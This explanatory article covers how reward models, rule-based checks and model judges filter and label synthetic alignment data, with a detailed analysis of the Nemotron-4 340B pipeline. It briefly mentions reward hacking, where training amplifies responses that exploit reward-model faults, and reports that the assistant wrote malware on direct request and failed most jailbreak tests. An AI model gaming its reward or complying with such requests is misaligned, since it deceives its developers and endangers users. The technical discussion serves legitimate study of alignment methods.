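# Reward models and rule-based checks as gates on synthetic alignment data

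## Why synthetic training data is filtered

Synthetic alignment data is material that a language model writes and developers use to train an assistant's behaviour. It can be prompts, responses to prompts, or labels that mark which of two responses is better. Alignment here means getting the assistant to act as its developers and users intend. The model that writes the data is called the generator, and the model trained on it is called the student, which may be a later version of the generator. A gate is an automatic check that decides whether a sample enters the training set, or whether it is labelled the better or worse response in a comparison.

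A gate can be a reward model, a rule-based check or a model judge. A reward model scores a response by predicting how people, or another model, would rate it against alternatives. A rule-based check is an ordinary program that applies a fixed criterion, such as a matching answer, a passed unit test or a required format. A model judge is a general language model prompted to grade or classify samples. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering by reward model or model judge as common practice. *FineInstructions* (2026), a method for turning pre-training documents into pairs of instructions and answers, uses a threshold filter, which is a gate with a fixed cut-off. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters scores every pair from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5, and only pairs that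 score at least 4 are kept.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, and it follows instructions badly. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave tasks to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and mostly got back irrelevant, repetitive text that ran on too long.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-stage method that OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models and that later work took as its template. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. In the second, contractors ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. In the third, reinforcement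 learning, the fine-tuned model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Developers have since added variants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on preference pairs, each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program, such as one that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. All these methods need data, and a language model can supply most of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this whole phase of training (known as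 post-training), Lambert says that models now write new prompts, modify old ones, answer them, compare the answers, and filter the results.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers take off the final layer, the one that predicts the next token, and fit one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The training data contains no such numbers, only records of which response somebody preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. For responses A and B to the same prompt:

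$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training then minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response is well ahead and grows roughly linearly with the gap when the rejected one is ahead, so each pair the model misorders pushes the two scores towards the right order. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

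The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no probability. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and OpenAI's team set one by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Best-of-n sampling, which developers' reports also call rejection sampling, draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, so it relies on the same kind of comparison the reward model was trained on. A threshold filter compares responses to different prompts against one fixed number, and the formula alone does not guarantee that a score of 3 on one prompt means the same as a 3 on another.

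The comparisons are also noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate test that split labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. The reward models therefore predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would, but still disagreed with the labeller on more than a quarter of pairs.

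### Why models write the data, and why somebody has to check it

Cost is the easiest reason to quantify. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model.

Cheap data made larger datasets possible. Stanford's Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and on the order of 10 million training tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a synthetic reasoning dataset from 2025, has more than a million samples and on the order of 10 billion tokens.

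Another concern, raised by Wang and colleagues, is that people who write instructions by hand tend to write popular language-processing tasks and miss the variety of what users want. OpenAI's usage data supports this. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in public datasets, made up only about 18% of what its customers did with the models, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

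Early models wrote too poorly for their output to be of much use as training data. According to Lambert, this changed with GPT-4-class models, which could both write and grade answers reliably enough to run a data pipeline. Synthetic responses have largely replaced human ones for SFT. The shift is less complete for preference data, because the leading laboratories still regard human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Some developers use synthetic data almost exclusively. Nvidia, for example, reported that it made up over 98% of the alignment data for its Nemotron-4 340B model.

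The first reason to check synthetic data is that it contains errors. Wang's team drew 200 instructions at random from its finished dataset, which had already been filtered, and had an expert on the team review them with one worked example for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was a correct and acceptable response in only 58%, and every part of the sample was valid in 54%.

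Training a model repeatedly on its own output can also cause model collapse, in which the model drifts towards a narrower range of text, loses rare facts and styles, and amplifies small mistakes. Lambert associates collapse mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and says measures such as strong quality filters, deduplication and mixing sources largely prevent it.

Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human preference labels are high in noise and low in bias, while model-written labels are low in noise and high in bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but bias does not, and a gate with the same bias as the generator cannot remove it.

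### Three early gates

Self-Instruct filtered its synthetic data only with rules, none of which tested whether an answer was right. It started with a pool of 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates had written. At each step, it prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, to generate new ones. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word-sequence overlap from 0 to 1, was below 0.7 against every existing instruction. Other rules removed instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", because a text model could not handle them, along with instructions that were too long or too short, outputs that repeated the input, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. The final dataset had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

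Training GPT-3 on this set raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT trained on human annotations. Nearly half of the reviewed sample had some flaw, which suggests that filtering may not have to be strict. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the faulty examples were in the right format or partly correct, which was enough to teach a model how to follow instructions. Examples with such flaws would probably not be enough to teach a model what is true.

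*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rules with a reward model. Its method, reward-ranked fine-tuning, draws K responses to each prompt from the current model, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and repeats. The acceptance rate (the share of candidates that pass) is therefore 1/K. The starting model was LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, after fine-tuning on a public set of human-labelled conversations. Its responses scored an average of 0.77 on the reward model's scale. RAFT with K = 32 raised the average to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO and 1.87 for the responses that people had preferred in the dataset.

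In the last of those comparisons, the same reward model selected the training data and scored the result, so a high score shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't establish whether the responses got better. People also preferred the RAFT model to two PPO models in a small test of 100 prompts. It won 66 comparisons, lost 14 and tied 20 against one, and won 44 and lost 32 against the other.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, filtered the comparisons used to train a reward model. Their system, ALMoST, used no human preference labels for its synthetic pairs. It generated five responses to each prompt from LLaMA models of different sizes, prompted with different example conversations, and ranked the responses by assuming that larger models, more examples and better examples produce better responses. The researchers acknowledge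 that this assumption is often wrong about individual pairs, so they applied two filters. The first, a heuristic filter, discarded responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen response was suspiciously short. The second kept a pair only if a separate reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange question sites, preferred the same response. About 13,000 pairs remained.

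Kim's team then measured what each filter had contributed, by checking the finished reward model against human choices from a public dataset.

| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs, both filters | 65.2% |
| Without the StackExchange reward model | 63.3% |
| Without the heuristic filter | 55.5% |
| No training: always pick the longer response | 59.4% |
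| 43,835 human-labelled pairs | 71.8% |

The crude filter accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the reward model performed worse than a baseline that only counts length. The learned filter added about two points.

### A gate and a reward

ALMoST used its finished reward model in two ways. The reward model picked the best of four candidate replies at each turn of a simulated conversation, which produced roughly 20,000 conversations of SFT data for LLaMA-7B. It also scored that same model's responses during PPO. The same network can thus serve as both a gate on training data and a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the two roles easy to conflate.

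A gate keeps or drops finished samples, and ordinary SFT then treats all the kept samples equally, however narrowly they passed. A reward acts during training. The score of each new response changes the model's weights, and the updated model writes the next batch. A single pass through a gate can only select from what the generator happened to write, whereas reinforcement learning can make formerly rare responses common, including any that score well because of a fault in the reward model. Practitioners call this reward hacking. To limit it, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from those of the SFT model.

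Filtering also lets developers read the kept samples before training on them. Dong and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method because developers can notice reward hacking early. Separating generation from training also lets the samples come from a different model than the one being trained. In their experiments, the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B reached a mean reward of 0.74 when trained on filtered responses from LLaMA-7B, against 0.21 when trained on its own filtered responses.

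Repeating the loop blurs the boundary between filtering and reinforcement learning. One round of RAFT acts as a gate, but fifteen rounds, each starting from the model the last one produced, push the student towards whatever scores highest, much as PPO does but in larger steps.

### The argument for relying on a gate

Behind the practice lies an argument that a good enough gate makes synthetic data a safe source of aligned behaviour, whatever the faults of the generator. It has four premises:

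1. Filtering moves the data towards what the check scores highly.
2. The check tracks what the developer wants.
3. What the check cannot see does no harm.
4. A model trained on the kept data acquires what the gate selected, and goes on doing so over repeated rounds.

The best of several samples cannot score lower on average than a single sample. In the RAFT experiments, the best of eight initially averaged 2.48, compared with 0.77 for the starting model. The size of the increase, and what else changes in the data, depend on the generator and on how strictly the gate selects.

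The case for filtering depends mostly on the second premise, that the check matches what the developer wants, and InstructGPT shows how even a careful developer can fall short of it. OpenAI asked its labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they compared outputs for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the team cared more about those. The reward model therefore learned somewhat different priorities from the ones OpenAI later applied. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the preferences came from a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. When a check departs from what the developer wants, a stricter gate makes the data worse, because a larger share of what passes reflects the check's mistakes.

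Scores cannot establish premise 3, because it concerns what they leave out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have some evidence on a milder version of the problem, in which one gate misses a fault that another catches. They planted known faults in synthetic data and ran two gates over it, a reward model and a check for hallucination (claims that the source material does not support). The two gates rejected largely different samples. A developer who had used only the reward model would have kept, with good scores, much of what the hallucination check rejected. Some properties of text may escape every gate in use, and premise 3 requires those to be harmless too.

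RAFT gives some support to premise 4, on what the student acquires, because the reward rose over successive rounds until it levelled off, which took 10 to 12 rounds at the larger values of K. But a model usually goes through further training after it has trained on data of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) compared hundreds of SFT configurations of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found essentially no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after the reinforcement learning that followed. It recommends putting less effort into filtering the reasoning steps and more into verifying final answers during reinforcement learning. Results from one model of that size and one dataset are not enough to show that the same is true of larger systems. If the pattern did hold more widely, a later stage that removes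 the errors a gate let through could also remove the good behaviour that the gate selected.

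## The Nemotron-4 340B pipeline, step by step

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA used a reward model to filter and label synthetic alignment data, in more detail than developers usually give. In June 2024 the company released three models with 340 billion parameters each: a base model, an assistant and the reward model. Newer models have long since surpassed them, and the pipeline is now mainly useful as a historical record of where one developer placed its gates.

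One language model wrote prompts, and others answered them or held whole conversations. NVIDIA then used gates to select the conversations for SFT and the chosen answer in each preference pair. People supplied about 20,000 samples. Half were examples for SFT, and half were human-rated data from HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA used both to train the reward model and in preference training. Models generated the rest, which made up over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training.

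### A score made of five ratings

NVIDIA's reward model gives each response five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, usually on a scale from 0 to 4, whereas OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT gave a single number. NVIDIA built its model from the 340B base model, with a final layer of five outputs, and trained it to reproduce annotators' ratings of the responses in HelpSteer2.

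Complexity here refers to the language of a response. Under the guidelines, annotators give a 0 to wording a child could follow and a 4 to professional vocabulary, such as that of a lawyer or an engineer. Verbosity measures how long a response is relative to what the prompt asked for, from as short as possible to long-winded.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) gives two reasons for training reward models on ratings instead of preferences. First, longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a reward model trained only on preferences may learn to reward length itself. Predicting verbosity as a separate rating helps the model distinguish length from quality. Second, the paper argues that scores are comparable across prompts because ratings have a fixed scale. A threshold filter needs this comparability, which Bradley-Terry scores do not guarantee.

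For developers who want a single number, NVIDIA recommends a weighted sum on the reward model's card:

$$S = 0.3\,H + 0.74\,C + 0.46\,K + 0.47\,X - 0.33\,V$$

Here H is helpfulness, C correctness, K coherence, X complexity and V verbosity. Wang and colleagues found the weights by searching for the values that scored best on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model is right if it scores the better response higher. The positive weight on complexity therefore reflects what helped to separate better responses from worse ones on one benchmark.

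### Prompts from a model and from users

Most of the synthetic prompts came from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a permissively licensed model from Mistral. NVIDIA had it list broad topics and subtopics of each, and added others by hand, for a total of 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions about every topic, then rewrote them with more detail because the first versions were usually very short. For writing tasks, it combined a topic with a type of document, such as an essay or a newsletter. NVIDIA also gave it web pages from a public collection, and it wrote instructions about them, such as a request for a summary.

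Prompts for mathematics and coding started from keywords, about 17,000 for mathematics and 12,000 for Python. Some were names of Wikipedia entries that Mixtral had classified as relevant, and others came from NVIDIA's Python training data or from lists its staff had compiled.

Some prompts included a requirement that a program can check, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs. NVIDIA took the templates for these requirements from the paper that introduced IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and evaluated the finished assistant on the same benchmark. For preference training, NVIDIA also wrote prompts that contain a question, a reply and a follow-up question, because most preference data covers only a single exchange.

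Real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. NVIDIA mixed them with the synthetic prompts and divided the pool into an SFT split and a preference split with no prompts in common. It removed LMSYS prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the SFT split but left them in the preference split. SFT trains the model to imitate whatever response it sees, including a bad answer to a dangerous request. A preference pair can contain a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, and training moves the model towards the safe one if the gate has labelled the pair correctly.

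NVIDIA also compared the difficulty of synthetic prompts and real users' prompts by having Mixtral answer both and using the reward model to rate the answers for helpfulness. Answers to synthetic prompts scored higher on average, from which NVIDIA inferred that real users' prompts are harder and more complex. Filtering both sources with a single score threshold would therefore reject more of the answers to real prompts, and the remaining data would lean towards requests that are easier than the ones users make.

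### Dialogues and an undisclosed threshold

Each synthetic dialogue for SFT has three turns, and a model wrote both the user and assistant sides. NVIDIA found that it had to tell the model what sort of user to play. In one prompt it asked only for a follow-up question, in another for a complex one, and in a third for a short, critical question in a realistic tone. NVIDIA then removed polite phrases such as thanks from the user turns to make them look more like real questions.

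The model generated dialogues with greedy sampling, which always takes the most probable next token. Repeating a prompt would therefore produce the same text, so NVIDIA could not choose among several attempts. Instead, the reward model scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA discarded those below a fixed threshold. NVIDIA does not disclose the threshold, the acceptance rate, or how it combined the ratings of several assistant turns into one score for the dialogue.

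Small details of such a filter can decide what gets through. Suppose that a developer uses the weighted sum from the model card and keeps every answer that scores at least 6.2. Two answers both receive 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The first is short and plain, with 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, while the second is longer and uses more advanced language, with 2 for each:

$$S_1 = 0.3(4) + 0.74(4) + 0.46(4) + 0.47(1) - 0.33(1) = 6.14$$

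$$S_2 = 0.3(4) + 0.74(4) + 0.46(4) + 0.47(2) - 0.33(2) = 6.28$$

Both answers have full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but the filter keeps only the more complex and more verbose one. An extra point of complexity adds 0.47 to the score and an extra point of verbosity subtracts 0.33, so an answer with one more point of each scores 0.14 higher.

Greater complexity can also offset some loss of correctness. Losing a point of correctness lowers the score by 0.74, while gaining two points of complexity adds 0.94. But less correct answers usually get lower helpfulness ratings too (the two ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2). Losing a point on both subtracts 1.04, slightly more than two points of complexity add.

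The threshold of 6.2 and the two answers are invented, and NVIDIA does not report using these weights for filtering. It may have used others. In experiments with a smaller reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues selected preference pairs with the formula 0.65H + 0.8C + 0.45K, which leaves out complexity and verbosity. Under that formula, the two answers would tie at 7.6. Understanding what a gate like this selects for therefore requires knowing the weights as well as the threshold.

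### A different gate for code

When NVIDIA trained the model on all tasks at once, some behaviours interfered with others, and adjusting the data mixture did not solve the problem for coding. NVIDIA therefore ran SFT in two stages, first on about 800,000 coding samples and then on 200,000 samples of many kinds. The second stage included 2% of the coding samples so that the model would not forget how to code.

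The coding samples came from *Genetic Instruct* (Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues, 2024), a method in which models alter and recombine existing tasks. One model writes a new task by imitating several examples or changing a single one, and a second model writes the solution. A parser rejects code with invalid syntax. A model judge then reads the task and solution together and passes or fails the pair.

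No step of this procedure runs the code. Majumdar and colleagues consider running it the ideal test, but difficult in practice because a program may depend on missing software or be part of a much larger program. In their main experiments, which came after the Nemotron-4 run, Mixtral-8x22B wrote the tasks, wrote the solutions and judged them, so the gate had the same biases as the generator. NVIDIA does not name the models that did these jobs for Nemotron-4.

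The second SFT stage also included data shaped largely by the instructions given to the generator. To stop the assistant from inventing answers to requests it cannot carry out, such as ordering a pizza, NVIDIA gave a model some human-written examples of such requests and had it write more. NVIDIA then instructed the model to decline these requests and trained the assistant on the refusals.

### Three ways to label a preference pair

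The HelpSteer2 pairs covered too narrow a range of prompts for preference training, and NVIDIA wanted responses from its newer, better models, so it had several intermediate versions of the assistant answer each prompt. To get harder comparisons, it also drew several responses from the version that did best on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. NVIDIA then had to decide which response in each pair was better.

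Some prompts have answers that a program can check. For maths problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, NVIDIA compared each response with the known solution. For prompts with a formal requirement, it could check the response with a short Python program. NVIDIA then labelled correct responses as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected.

Most prompts have no such answer, and NVIDIA first used a model judge for these. The judge read the prompt and both responses, wrote a short explanation, and picked a winner or declared a tie. It was instructed to consider accuracy, depth and level of detail, among other things, and to ignore length. Model judges can favour a response because of its position, so NVIDIA ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and kept only pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. This removes verdicts that depend on position, but not a consistent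 preference for a certain style, which produces the same verdict in both orders.

Later versions of the dataset used the reward model instead of the model judge, scoring each response separately and ranking the responses by score. NVIDIA switched because of results on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, where both responses are good and the difference between them is small. The reward model picked the better response in 87% of cases and the model judge in 54%, while guessing would give 50%. A developer comparing several answers from its best model usually faces this kind of choice.

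NVIDIA does not name the judge that scored 54%, and some other general models scored much higher on the same category. The scores it lists include 80.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 74.3% for a January 2024 version of GPT-4, 70.4% for GPT-4o, and 60.3% for Claude 3 Opus. NVIDIA may not have been free to use these models because, as Wang and colleagues point out, many providers' terms forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which anyone could download, scored 58.9%.

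The reward model also had an advantage because Wang's team had chosen its weights on RewardBench, so the test was not entirely independent. The effect is probably small, since there were only five weights and thousands of comparisons. The result is good evidence that a specialised reward model was better than the general models of early 2024 at telling a very good answer from a good one, but the 33-point gap depends heavily on which judge NVIDIA used.

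### A strict gate for DPO and a looser one for RPO

NVIDIA trained the assistant on these pairs first with DPO and then with a method of its own, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Both methods start from the same quantity:

$$a = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

π(y) is the probability the model being trained assigns to a response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability it assigned before this stage. The chosen response is y_c, the rejected one is y_l, and β is a constant. The value of a starts at zero and rises as the model favours the chosen response more than it did before. DPO minimises −log σ(a), where σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

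The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so a model can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. NVIDIA saw this happen even when the chosen responses were of high quality. It also found that long training tended to raise the score on one benchmark while lowering it on another, for example raising MT-Bench and lowering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

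As a remedy, NVIDIA added a small amount of ordinary SFT on the chosen responses, which required a stricter gate. Plain DPO only requires the chosen response to be better than the rejected one, but a response the model also learns to imitate has to be good in its own right. Where no ground truth existed, NVIDIA used the reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses, which produced a dataset of 160,000 pairs.

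DPO also ignores how much better the chosen response is. Its loss keeps falling as a grows, so it keeps pushing the two responses apart even if they are almost equally good, and the model unlearns good answers that happened to come second. RPO gives a a target. The target is the gap in score between the two responses:

$$b = \eta\left[r(y_c) - r(y_l)\right]$$

$$L = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

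Here r is the reward model's score and η is a scaling constant, which NVIDIA set to 1. The loss L is zero when a equals b. Its slope with respect to a is σ(a) − σ(b), so training raises a when it is below b and lowers it when it is above. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from NVIDIA, shows that DPO is the special case in which b is infinite. The slope is then σ(a) − 1, which is always negative, so DPO keeps pushing to widen the gap however large it already is.

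If the weighted sum were the score, the two answers from the worked example would differ by 0.14. RPO's target would then be σ(0.14), a preference of about 53.5% for the wordier answer. A gap of 3 points would give a target of about 95%. DPO's target would be 100% in both cases.

NVIDIA used 300,000 pairs for RPO and filtered the chosen responses less strictly than for DPO. It doesn't report either cut-off or explain the change. One likely reason is that it also reduced the weight of the added SFT loss to 0.00001, the bottom of the range it had tried for DPO. The model imitated the chosen responses less as a result, so their absolute quality mattered less.

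RPO also makes the student depend more closely on the reward model, because the scores directly shape training as well as gate the data. Under DPO, a scoring error affects an accepted pair only if it reverses the order of the two responses. RPO also trains the student on the size of the gap between the scores, so an exaggerated gap does harm even when the order is right.

The score gap itself may not have helped much. Sun and colleagues compared DPO and RPO on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, using the Nemotron-4 reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. On held-out prompts from real users, the 70B model beat its SFT starting point in 81.7% of comparisons when trained with DPO and 78.7% with RPO. For the 8B model, the figures were 70.5% and 69.1%. They conclude that the two methods perform similarly when well tuned, if the pairs are collected in advance, as they were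 for Nemotron-4.

### Training a strong model on a weaker model's data

NVIDIA changed the model that generated its synthetic data between rounds. It worked on alignment while it was still pre-training the base model, in a loop it calls iterative weak-to-strong alignment. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct generated the first round of dialogues and preference data. NVIDIA used this data to train an unfinished version of its own base model, 340B-Interm-1-Base, and the resulting assistant, 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, outperformed Mixtral. NVIDIA then used that assistant to generate the second round of data, and trained another intermediate base model on it to produce 340B-Interm-2-Chat.

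NVIDIA concludes from this that a model can outperform the one that generated its training data. The claim is plausible, because SFT and preference training can bring out abilities that a base model already has. The intermediate base model was better than Mixtral's base model before any alignment training, and NVIDIA attributes the progress to both stronger base models and better data. It reports no experiment that separates these two effects for this loop, and no benchmark scores for the two intermediate assistants.

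The word "weak" also applies only to the generator. NVIDIA built the reward model used for the later datasets on its own 340B base model and trained it on human ratings, so the gate added information that Mixtral did not have. The loop is a fairly gentle test of the premise about repeated rounds, because it had two documented rounds and each trained a new base model instead of continuing from the previous student. Faults in the first assistant could reach the second only through the data that the first one wrote.

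### Results at each stage

NVIDIA tested the final assistant after every stage of its training. In the table, HumanEval is a test of Python programming, on which the base model had scored 57.3. The IFEval column gives the percentage of prompts for which the model met every requirement.

| Stage | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code SFT | 6.79 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
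| General SFT | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

DPO on the strictly filtered pairs changed benchmark scores little. The first round of RPO improved them much more, especially IFEval, which rose by 16.5 points. NVIDIA reports that RPO improved all metrics uniformly, which is true of the three rounds together, but HumanEval fell in the second round and MT-Bench in the third.

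The rise on IFEval has several possible causes. RPO used nearly twice as many pairs as DPO, with a different loss and a looser filter, and NVIDIA did not vary these one at a time. The preference data also contained requirements from IFEval's templates, and a program could check which responses met them. The improvement may therefore come more from this rule-based check than from the reward model, and it may be smaller for other kinds of instructions.

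None of these runs left out a gate. NVIDIA gives no results for an assistant trained on the dialogues that its threshold rejected, or on preference pairs without the quality filter. The table shows that the whole pipeline produced a capable assistant, but not how much the filtering contributed.

NVIDIA also asked trained annotators to compare the assistant with GPT-4-1106-preview, OpenAI's model from November 2023, on 136 prompts. The assistant won 28.2% of the comparisons, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%, so the two were about equal on a test of that size. The annotators found 20.1% of the assistant's answers too long, against 25.7% of GPT-4's. If the filters did favour wordy answers, the effect was not large enough to make the assistant wordier than GPT-4.

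Safety was not one of the five ratings. For unsafe prompts in the preference split, the reward model had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones in the later datasets. It did so in 91.5% of cases in RewardBench's safety category, which tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when the request is unsafe. Wang and colleagues were surprised by this good result because HelpSteer2 does not focus on safety. They suggest that annotators' ideas of helpfulness and safety may overlap.

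A safety classifier, which can make mistakes, flagged few of the finished assistant's answers to a standard set of risky prompts as unsafe, about as few as for Llama 3 70B Instruct. The assistant did less well when NVIDIA tested it with Garak, a program that probes models for weaknesses. It complied with some direct requests to write malware and passed fewer than 30% of the jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

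## How much alignment data is synthetic

NVIDIA counts over 98% of the alignment examples for Nemotron-4 340B as synthetic, including those in which a person wrote the question and a model wrote the answer. Other ways of counting the same data give quite different results, so a synthetic share means little unless the reader knows which parts of each example the developer considered and whether it counted examples or tokens.

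### Parts and units

A person or a model can supply each part of an SFT example or a preference pair, and many examples mix the two. If a chatbot user types a question, a model answers it twice, and a reward model labels the better answer, three of the four parts are synthetic. NVIDIA counts the whole pair as synthetic in its calculation. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes every response, so people can contribute only the prompts and the grading.

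NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a model with 550 billion parameters, shows how much the choice of part matters. Take six of the SFT datasets whose sizes it gives:

- 3.7 million solutions to maths problems
- 3.5 million solutions to competitive programming problems
- 370,000 sessions in which a model works at a computer terminal
- 135,000 safety samples
- about 100,000 samples of code for graphics processors
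- 21,700 web research sessions

The six datasets together hold about 7.8 million examples. Models wrote all the responses, so the collection is 100% synthetic if only responses are counted. But about 45% of the examples have human-written prompts, because the programming problems came from contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder, where people write them. The true figure is probably higher, because the maths problems came from earlier collections that likely include human-written ones.

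Counting tokens instead of examples usually raises the synthetic share, because models write longer responses than people do. NVIDIA discarded every reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens for its newest models (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). In a hypothetical dataset with 90,000 model-written responses of 5,000 tokens each and 10,000 human-written answers of 300 tokens each, people would have written 10% of the answers but only 0.7% of the tokens.

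Developers also tend to train only on the assistant's side of a conversation. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA calculated the loss only on assistant turns, so the model received the user's words as context but was not trained to produce them. A dataset of human questions and model answers is entirely synthetic if we count only the tokens the model is trained to produce.

The synthetic share also depends on which training stages are counted, because some material that shapes an assistant's behaviour now appears in pre-training, and a count of SFT and preference data excludes it. For example, NVIDIA pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra partly on multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios. It built the questions from two existing research datasets of situations, norms and actions, and used a Qwen model from Alibaba to write out the reasoning.

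### Taking the 98% apart

Nemotron-4's alignment training used 800,000 examples for code SFT, 200,000 for general SFT, 160,000 pairs for DPO and 300,000 for RPO, or 1.46 million in all. Humans annotated roughly 20,000 of these, or 1.4%. The other 98.6% were synthetic, which matches NVIDIA's claim.

The four sets may overlap. General SFT reused 2% of the code examples (16,000), and RPO may have reused some or all of the DPO pairs under its looser filter. The claim holds even if RPO reused all of them, since there would then be about 1.28 million distinct examples and a human share of 1.6%.

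Human-made data from outside the pipeline could make more difference. NVIDIA also trained on FinQA (questions about financial reports), WikiTableQuestions (questions about Wikipedia tables) and human-annotated questions about documents. It does not say how many examples it took from each, or whether the 20,000 includes them. Between about 6,000 and 9,000 additional human examples, depending on the overlap, would have pushed the synthetic share below 98%, and it would have taken at least 44,000 to push it below 95%. The way NVIDIA classified a few public datasets could therefore determine whether the share is over 98%, but the great majority of the data would be synthetic either way.

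Code accounts for 55% of the total and raises the synthetic share. Without the code stage, the 20,000 human examples would make up 3% of the data. If all 10,000 human SFT examples went into general SFT, which seems likely, they made up 5% of that stage and 1% of all SFT data. On the same assumption, their share rises to 2.1% when repeats are counted, because NVIDIA went through the general set three times and the code set only once.

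None of these figures measures the share of prompts that people wrote. Users of public chatbots supplied the LMSYS prompts and the opening questions from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. People also wrote the GSM8K and MATH problems. NVIDIA says it mixed its prompt sources in a balanced ratio but does not give the ratio. The human share of prompts was certainly larger than 1.4% and may have been many times larger.

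Although 98% of the alignment data was synthetic, the reward model filtered or labelled at most 660,000 examples, or 45% of the total. A model judge checked the other 800,000, which were code examples. The real number was lower than 660,000, since other checks labelled some of the preference pairs and part of the general SFT data came from existing datasets.

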